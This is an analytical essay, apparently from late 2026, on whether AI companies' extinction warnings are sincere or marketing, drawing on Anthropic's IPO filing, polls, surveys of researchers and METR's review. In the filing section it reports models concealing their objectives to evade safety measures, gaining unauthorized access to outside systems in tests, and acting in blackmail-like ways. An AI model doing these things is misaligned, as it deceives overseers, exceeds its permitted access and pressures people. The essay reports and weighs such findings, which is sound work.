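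Anthropic's S-1 still contained the leaked draft's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic also acknowledged that the concern existed "within our organization". Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It doubted that any single insurer, or perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

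American securities law lets shareholders sue over a serious risk that a company leaves out of its prospectus. They don't sue over a listed risk that never came about, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Anthropic had particular reason to include extinction because its chief executive had been talking about it for years. The risk factors are therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, and weaker evidence of salesmanship, since a company is unlikely to make a sales pitch in 93 pages of legal warnings.

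The letter to shareholders from Anthropic's founders is a better place to look for a sales pitch. They wrote that to build AI is to harness cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Merchant had described this kind of pitch in 2023, with the danger offered as proof of the power. But the founders also said they had started Anthropic largely to help avoid the dangers. Ortutay thought that AI's enormous risk and potential together were in some ways the company's main selling point, and added that it courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety. That fits Smith's idea of a company that says its version is less likely to kill you.

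Anthropic also listed its own outspokenness as a risk in its IPO filing (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company told investors that its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential politicians, which could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment over government contracts or visas for its staff. It did not name the politicians, but Trump had called Amodei a "perfect little angel" in a hostile post the month before. The company said it expected to keep speaking out.

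This is the nearest thing to an official statement that the warnings hurt Anthropic, and the company had to answer for its accuracy. But it is one-sided, because a company lists what may hurt it under risk factors and would never add there that its alarming statements had helped sales. Anthropic's most damaging dispute with Washington was over how the Pentagon could use its models, not over extinction warnings. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

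### Why the share price can't settle it

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. They began trading on 19 November and closed the first day 17 percent higher, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price, according to a later Fortune report.

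Anthropic was worth more than almost any other company on earth just after it had spent 93 pages explaining how it might go wrong, as a critic could point out. Its valuation would probably have been high anyway, because its revenue had grown very fast, its models were among the best available, and investors were paying heavily for anything connected with AI. The chipmaker Nvidia did extremely well out of the same boom while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was criticizing other executives for saying that AI would destroy jobs. Since both companies prospered with such different messages, the boom explains more of their success than the messages do.

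Economists' standard method for isolating the effect of a piece of news is the event study. They take the change in a company's share price over the hours or days around the announcement and subtract the change in the market as a whole. They also check that nothing else happened to the company in that time. They repeat this over many announcements because any single one may coincide with something they missed.

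Anthropic had no public share price when Amodei published his essay, so nobody can measure how its shares reacted to the September warnings. Other technology companies were listed, and stocks opened a little lower on the Monday after the essay, but Primack couldn't say how much of that came from the uproar about AI and how much from oil prices and interest rates. On 24 November, after Anthropic's listing, Axios reported that many employees thought their companies' strongest models were unsafe to release. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price the same week. That is awkward for the claim that the warnings were marketing, because the shares should have risen if fear was good for them. But shares often swing in their first days, and a single week proves very little in either direction.

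Investors can also fully believe an extinction warning and still buy the company's shares. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and is choosing between $1,000 of Anthropic shares and $1,000 of government bonds. If everyone dies, he has no use for either, so the 10 percent chance cuts the value of both by the same proportion and doesn't affect his choice. Investors' calm after a warning is therefore not evidence about whether the warning is true, and it doesn't show that they found the warning attractive.

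A disaster short of extinction could ruin Anthropic and leave the bonds untouched, so an investor choosing between them has good reason to worry about one. In its filing, the company warned that a serious accident involving any firm's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described weighing the technology's promise against its peril as a challenge unique to the company's public investors.

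### The costs

While the money was coming in, the public was turning against AI. A couple of months after his cursed-microwave article, Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* that basically every recent poll showed Americans turning strongly against the technology. He cited a Pew Research Center chart as an example and thought the turn was sharpest among independent voters. Earlier American surveys had already consistently found more people concerned than excited about AI, according to *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, though many people chose the middle answer when the pollster offered one. People's worries included job losses and existential threats.

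Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* blames executives for AI's falling poll numbers, arguing that they told people their product could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed them. But falling polls don't show that the warnings put people off AI, just as rising valuations don't show that the warnings helped sell it. People have had other reasons to turn against AI, and the polls don't show what they would have thought of it if the industry had been more cheerful.

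Resistance to data centers has even less to do with extinction. Anthropic named it as a business risk, but Ortutay quotes the company attributing it to environmental impact, land and water use, and the allocation of scarce electricity. Those grievances would exist without the extinction warnings, so any anger the warnings may have added is hard to detect.

The political consequences are easier to trace. By May, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had earlier focused on copyright and data centers' water use, was warning of catastrophic risk from AI. The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of new models before their release, and that Trump's hands-off policy had begun to change after Anthropic announced Mythos. Several senators had proposed studying whether to nationalize AI companies. Smith cites all of this as a reason for the industry to change its message.

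Some AI industry leaders did change their message. Altman said that the purpose of AI was not to take people's jobs and called AI executives who predicted mass job losses "tone-deaf". He had written in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labor would "fall toward zero", but by 2024 he was already saying that people would always find new things to do, so this wasn't a complete reversal. Smith counted 12 uses of the term "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, in OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles and two in its 2026 statement.

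Olson had claimed that fear worked brilliantly, and had named job losses as one of the executives' new selling points. Within weeks Altman, the best-known of them, was criticizing others for using it. This is evidence against her claim, at least where jobs are concerned, because companies don't usually abandon advertising that works. Smith suggested, however, that Altman might be presenting OpenAI as the friendlier alternative to Anthropic, whose chief executive was still predicting a disaster for workers. In that case the softer message was also a sales pitch, aimed at customers whom the earlier one had put off.

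Anthropic, which had been more alarming than OpenAI, had recently overtaken it in revenue and valuation, which could support Olson's argument. Smith reports this too, but warns that it is hard to compare companies that don't publish full accounts. The two firms also differed in what they sold and to whom. Smith concedes part of Merchant's case, writing that talk of replacing people might go down well with corporate customers and investors who dream of eliminating labor costs, "but eventually you get the rakes and pitchforks".

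### The distraction charge

Kenan Malik (2023) made the distraction charge concrete in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, an Observer column published on 11 June. It began with Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man whom police in Georgia arrested in November 2022. Louisiana had issued warrants for him over two thefts, although he had never been there. The warrants rested only on a false match by facial recognition software, which police documents called "a credible source". Reid spent six days in jail while his family paid for lawyers in two states. At that point, everyone American police were known to have arrested after a false match was Black.

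Malik argued that cases like this should be at the center of the debate about AI, and that an "obsession with fantasy fears" helps to hide them. Olson had made a similar complaint about the extinction statement a few days earlier. Malik also borrowed the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term "moral outsourcing", which means blaming machines for what people decide. People wrote the software, trained it, bought it and trusted it despite Reid's protests. Malik thought that talk of machines that might destroy us makes this easier to forget. Malik also thought it turns regulation into protection from machines, when regulation should let people decide together how to use them.

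Reid's arrest came six months before the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain why the police had faced no consequences for relying on such software until then. Malik could still argue that the statement kept the case from getting the attention it deserved afterwards. Whether it did depends on what newspapers and legislators would have discussed if nobody had mentioned extinction, and a single case can't show that.

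Kayser-Bril tries to show that the warnings affected European Union policy. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she was pushing to weaken the AI Act a few months later. He thinks the executives probably never met to plan this, but saw that the message worked and kept using it.

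The first half of the chronology is good evidence that the warnings changed what politicians talked about, but the second half is weaker. The European Union finished the Act after von der Leyen's speech and kept its rules on high-risk systems and on facial recognition, the technology that led to Reid being jailed. The Commission proposed postponing some of the high-risk rules only in November 2025, and it justified the delay as necessary to help European companies compete.

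Kayser-Bril also cites as a precedent Musk's promotion of the hyperloop, a train in a tube that nobody has built. He says Musk used it in 2013 to stop California's plans for high-speed rail. But California began construction on the line in 2015 and was still building it ten years later, so if that was Musk's aim, he failed.

### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge directly on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced the samples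 by gender and political ideology.

The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening paragraphs, one group on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one on harms AI already causes, and one on its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

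Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions.

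They also registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose their predictions after seeing the results. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck alone, so they calculated adjusted P values, which allow for the number of tests. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as unlikely to be luck. The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines.

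| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
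| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7 percent of the scale's range. Six of the seven figures for immediate harms are also positive, including the only one clearly different from zero, from February. They should be negative if the headlines distracted individual readers from those harms, as charged. Reading about extinction may make people a little warier of AI in general.

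The exception is the May result, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. Its adjusted P value narrowly misses the conventional threshold, so the result deserves some weight, but the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in June between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, on a scale from 1 to 10. Any distraction effect on readers is probably small.

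Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to be more engaged in AI policy, similarly argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

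The experiments also bear on the marketing charge, though less directly. After reading about extinction, people rated AI as more capable of destroying humanity, which is roughly the first step in Olson's 2023 argument. In the second step, an imagined executive concludes that such a powerful machine must be good for his business. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test the second step. They asked whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI, but not whether they would buy AI products. In May they also asked how powerful people thought AI was, though their published analysis concentrates on distraction. To test the second step, a researcher could show an extinction warning to half of a group of purchasing managers and then ask the whole group what they would pay for the same software.

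Some of the design's limits apply to the distraction charge too. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics were concerned about years of coverage. By February 2024 the control group had also lived through eight months of news about the extinction statement, so the experiments measure the effect of slightly more such news rather than of any at all. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whom people blame for AI's harms, so the experiments don't test Malik's point about moral outsourcing.

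In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the result weighs against the simple claim that warnings about extinction distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but an editor who runs a story about extinction has to leave another story off the front page, and a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on facial recognition.

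To test whether the extinction warnings drew attention away from AI's present harms, someone would have to count the stories, hearings and grants devoted to those harms before and after May 2023, and compare the later counts with the earlier trend. The later counts could be above or below that trend, since interest in extinction may also have attracted reporters and legislators who would otherwise have ignored AI.

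## Researchers outside the companies

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people were pushing a "demonstrably false" story that talk of extinction was "some sort of corporate PR stunt". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he said the concerns went back decades and that he had been in the field longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed.

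He allowed that the companies' chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to "hype up their product", and he thought the industry also wanted to make a lot of money. Some people in it, he said, would even like AI to replace humanity. But he thought the executives were mostly frightened of what they were about to build and hoped somebody would step in. He proposed ending the race by keeping everyone, including companies like OpenAI, from getting huge numbers of computer chips, which would go against those companies' interests.

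Columnists who call a warning marketing or regulatory capture explain it by what the speaker's company gains, and that explanation doesn't work for someone who has no company. If many such people give the same warning, an executive who gives it may agree with them, though he may also have noticed that holding a respectable opinion could help his business. So it matters how many outsiders give the warning and how independent they are of the companies.

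### Four professors and their ties

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) began his case against the charge with researchers outside the companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he wrote that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio "was affiliated with a major AI company". A later argument concerned what executives had said before they had companies.

Alexander's claim needs correcting for Hinton, who has been an outside researcher only since he left Google in May 2023. Google bought his small startup in 2013 and employed him part-time for ten years, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. Hinton has also invested in Cohere, which named him among its backers in 2021.

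Neither of Hinton's ties, to Cohere and to Google, gives him an obvious reason to exaggerate. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed the extinction debate as a distraction, and Google gained nothing when its most famous scientist left in alarm. Hinton was 75, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for someone in mid-career. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10 to 20 percent, while Alexander quotes him as saying 10 to 50 percent.

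Bengio fits Alexander's description better. He has spent his career at the University of Montreal, where he founded the research institute Mila. He also co-founded a startup that a software company bought in 2020, and he advised Microsoft for a time. His estimate on the same list is 20 percent. Since 2025 he has led LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safe AI and is funded by donations. Fear of AI can attract donations as well as investment.

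In September 2026 Bengio and others, including Margrethe Vestager, published a strategy for Europe that made resilience to AI crises one of its urgent objectives, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Vestager spent ten years as the European Union's competition commissioner and fined the largest technology companies, so she is unlikely to have joined a scheme to protect them.

Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, has argued since 2014 that an advanced machine will give you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. In his book *Human Compatible* he wrote that researchers could barely analyze the simplest decision-making systems, "let alone machines intelligent enough to design their own successors". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the passage and expresses doubt that anyone understands the problem much better now. The paper also quotes the website of a startup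 called Recursive, which promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence", so companies that do advertise superintelligence seem to prefer to call it safe.

Russell's center at Berkeley opened in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Krueger works outside the companies but is part of the campaign, since he earned his doctorate at Bengio's institute and helped start the 2023 extinction statement.

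Some researchers outside the companies used to work at them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the British government's AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

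### The survey of 2023

The estimates of AI risk listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from less than 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Famous people are a poor sample because anyone can pick a few of them to support a position. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts in Berkeley, tried to avoid this problem by writing to researchers across the field.

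For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. In October 2023 they emailed 18,459 working addresses, offering $50 for taking part in a survey. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but no risks. They got 2,778 responses, or 15 percent.

Each respondent got the first question in the table below and, at random, one of the other three.

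| What the survey asked people to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
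| Chance that AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The answers about losing control show how much wording matters. Losing control of AI is only one way it could ruin humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet people who were asked the narrower question gave a median probability twice as high as the median for the broader one. The same survey produced a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but the date for every occupation was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks.

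Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that only one study had found the effect, and that somebody who meant a millionth would type 0 or 1 into the box rather than 5. That is a good reply for the many people who typed 10 or 25, but it doesn't show what they would have typed after reading about lightning.

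The questions also cover outcomes other than death. Grace concedes that literal extinction may account for little of the probability, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and researchers often tell her they worry more about those. The figures therefore support a warning that humanity might permanently lose control better than they support a headline saying that AI will kill everyone.

### People who didn't answer

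Non-response could move the median more easily than Grace suggests in defending the survey. Only 15 percent of those invited answered, and 57.8 percent of them put at least a 5 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49 percent of the people who didn't answer would have agreed, the median for the whole group falls below 5 percent. A nine-point gap between people who answer surveys about the future of AI and people who don't is easy to imagine.

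Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 1,560 published AI researchers would still have put it at 5 percent or more, and hardly any of them run a company. The survey can't establish the field's exact average opinion, but it does refute the idea that only executives express this concern.

Grace has looked for signs that worried people were overrepresented among the survey's respondents. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought still gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. Researchers in industry and researchers in universities both gave medians of at least 5 percent, so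 the concern isn't confined to people whose employers sell AI.

People who come to hear about a subject do answer differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question before the event began, gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 percent range. If Grace's respondents had selected themselves as strongly, her medians would be very different.

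AI Impacts' first survey also found a median of 5 percent among its 352 respondents in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and had nothing to sell. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of 2 percent from a 2019 survey of 296 researchers.

Researchers do not seem to have gotten their fears from Altman. Between 2022 and 2023, when the company heads began their public warnings, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, and answers to the two repeated questions about extinction hardly changed.

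### Later surveys

Alexander's figures come from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The sample again consisted of people who had published at top AI venues, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics without a company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 70 percent the year before.

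If more than half the respondents said at least 10 percent, the median was also at least 10 percent. Opinion may not have changed since 2023, even though the median appears to have doubled. On the 2023 question about losing control, 51 percent of respondents already answered at least 10 percent, and the median was 10 percent.

Grace writes of tens of thousands of people who didn't reply, so the response rate was probably lower than in 2023, and perhaps well under 10 percent. Only twelve used the link she gave them to explain why, and two of those said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from research like hers, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Researchers who believe the distraction charge may therefore be missing from the results, though twelve replies are too few to tell how many.

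Another survey from the same year had a very different main finding. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, ahead of misuse, misinformation and jobs. Most respondents (87 percent) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 people whose answers the paper analyzes are about 4 percent of those invited.

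Both surveys can be right because they asked different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, while Grace asked how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about other problems. The 3 percent figure is good evidence for the columnists' view that most researchers care more about present problems, but it doesn't show that the other 97 percent consider extinction impossible.

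O'Donovan and colleagues also found that people in firms were more likely than people in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Seven percent of those in firms named hype as their own main worry, compared with 4 percent of those in universities. These answers give no sign that companies had taught their scientists to sell AI by frightening people.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In 2023, about 35 percent of Grace's respondents preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster, though the two surveys may not have asked the same question.

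*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. In the paper, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and AI could cause losses that large without threatening anyone's life.

### METR's review of Anthropic

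An outside evaluator can check a company's claims about its current models, whereas surveys collect opinions about the future. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, did this for Anthropic in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims that nobody intended, was low.

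METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

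METR, an independent reviewer, thought Anthropic had been too reassuring about its models. If Anthropic were exaggerating their danger to make them look powerful, a reviewer ought to find them less dangerous than Anthropic said. Anthropic tells the public that future AI might be catastrophic and that its current AI isn't, which is convenient for a company selling current AI. METR found the evidence for the claim about current AI poor but agreed that the present risk was low, so its review doesn't support anyone who thinks today's models are about to kill people.

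METR grew out of the nonprofit that Christiano founded, and its own founder used to work at OpenAI. It has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models.

### The outsiders who disagree

Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders doesn't account for some well-known people outside the companies who aren't worried about extinction or who think the worry does harm.

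Timnit Gebru has good reason to distrust Google, and she doesn't think extinction is the thing to fear from AI. She co-led the company's team on AI ethics until 2020. She says Google fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, while Google said she resigned. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders side with her in *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security that first ran in the New York Times. After leaving Google, Gebru founded an independent research institute. When the Future of Life Institute called for an AI pause in March 2023, she and her co-authors on the disputed paper replied that imagined futures distracted from the harm companies were already doing to workers, artists and people subjected to biased systems.

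Gary Marcus disagrees on narrower grounds. He sold an AI company to Uber and co-founded another, but no frontier developer employs him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he accepted that people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe what they say, but thought they had little expertise outside their technical work, particularly in how wars unfold.

He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or soon will be. Even if superintelligent machines were trying to, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how they would kill everyone, and he had never seen anyone do that well. This is a fair objection to Coxon's claim that AI might kill us all by the end of the decade. It has less force against a warning that people might permanently lose control, since a government can lose control of a country without everyone in it dying.

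LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. Alexander notes drily that LeCun "says he isn't worried". The joke is fair, because anyone who discounts Amodei's alarm because of his shares should discount LeCun's calm for the same reason. But LeCun's reasons might still be good.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and they don't think keeping control of it will require drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

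In 2023, 55 percent of Grace's respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers without a stake therefore hold views ranging from Narayanan's to Irving's, and many of them, though not all, are alarmed.

### Shared money

The objection to this evidence is that the outside researchers aren't really independent. Schneier and Sanders wrote that a "tech elite", partly inspired by effective altruism, was amplifying the doomsayers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and many of its members prioritize extinction risks. Marcus puts the movement's funding at close to a billion dollars or more. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the fears of extinction to a family of ideologies popular in Silicon Valley.

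O'Donovan and colleagues raise the same objection to Grace's surveys, which they say come from "an organisation with a focus on existential risk". The 2023 paper thanks Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to safety research, along with several leaders of effective altruism. The respondents it names include Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who organized the extinction statement.

Some of the people who pay for independent warnings have also owned shares in Anthropic, which, according to the columnists, profits from those warnings. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for much of the outside research on AI safety, invested in the same round. This is the best argument for distrusting the outsiders, but the columnists seldom make it and write mostly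 about the executives' own motives.

The argument explains only some of the evidence. Russell published his case two years before Open Philanthropy funded his center, and Bengio publicly changed his view in 2023, two years before LawZero and its donors appeared. Foundations normally give to people who already agree with them. Hinton had a salary from Google and gave it up.

Grace responds to the charge of pleasing funders by saying that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has had no need to please anybody. That isn't very reassuring, because the critics object to how easy the money is to find. Her 2022 experiment with logos is a better answer. She sent invitations under different combinations of names, including Oxford's, that of a leading extinction-risk institute and no name at all, and the response rates were much the same. The medians among people who had hardly thought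 about the subject are better evidence still, since a grant from Moskovitz can't have influenced people who had never heard of him.

Gebru's institute started with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and George Soros's Open Society Foundations, which have priorities of their own. That is not a reason to dismiss her arguments, and Russell's arguments should be judged by the same standard.

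Shared money and friendships do make the number of warnings less impressive. Krueger trained at Bengio's institute, METR came out of Christiano's, and most of these people signed the same letters. Agreement among ten scientists who have spent years persuading one another is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached the conclusion separately. Donors can also decide which scientists get a press office. Money may explain why extinction warnings are so prominent, but it doesn't explain well why a researcher with no grant from these donors puts the risk at 5 percent in Grace's survey.

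### Builders and forecasters

Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't teach anyone to predict its effects on civilization. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI but have no unusual skill at forecasting. The respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody can have a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it hasn't happened before.

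Some of the researchers' smaller predictions can now be checked. In 2023 Grace's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In a 2025 survey that the same review cites, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

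The researchers' 2023 forecasts about their own subject were off by more than twenty years, which is a reason to doubt their 5 percent estimate. They underestimated how fast AI would improve, while critics usually accuse the field of overestimating it. It doesn't follow that the danger is greater than they thought, since proving theorems and escaping control are different abilities.

The researchers may not know the arguments well either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Their estimates could be too low because they haven't studied the problem. Grace found that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, though that may be because people who are already worried think about them more.

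The objection that researchers forecast poorly is a strong argument against the claim that extinction is likely. It barely supports the charge that the warnings are marketing, because people with no product to sell can also forecast poorly. If thousands of researchers are mistaken about the risk, Altman and Amodei may be honestly mistaken too.

### The columnists and the scientists

Bengio and Russell were among the leading signatories of the pause letter that was in the news when Merchant wrote his column in March 2023, but he set out to explain the fears of Altman and Sutskever. Olson did make an exception that June for scientists with a long record of concern.

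Schneier and Sanders drew the distinction more carefully four months later. They grouped the people talking about AI by motive and put Hinton and Bengio among the doomsayers. They thought the doomsayers were making a misguided bet, but wrote that "these people are serious, and they mean the words they use". Separately, they wrote that Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for rules likely to protect the leading companies from startups.

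Later columns mostly focused on the executives again. Malik's case in 2024 rested on OpenAI's emails. Olson's examples in April 2026 were Altman, Amodei and Mythos, and she left out the scientists she had once exempted. On 10 September, Semafor reported Christiano's warning of a loss of control in the very near term. The next day Stoller wrote that the executives had engineered the panic. That does not explain why Christiano, who had left OpenAI five years earlier, would join in.

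## What executives said earlier, and employees who quit

Alexander's October 2026 essay also pointed to the timing of the warnings. The heads of the AI companies, Alexander wrote, "were giving the exact same warnings before they had AI companies". Someone who raises an alarm years before he has anything to sell is presumably not advertising. Alexander added that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb" and concluded that the marketing, distraction and capture stories are all "clearly false".

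The early warnings exist, but they are less uniform than Alexander suggests, and some of the speakers already had a use for them.

### Amodei in 2013 and 2017

On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Yudkowsky to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked on making superhuman AI safe. Three others joined them, including Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In MIRI's edited transcript (2014), Amodei mostly argues that Yudkowsky is overstating the problem.

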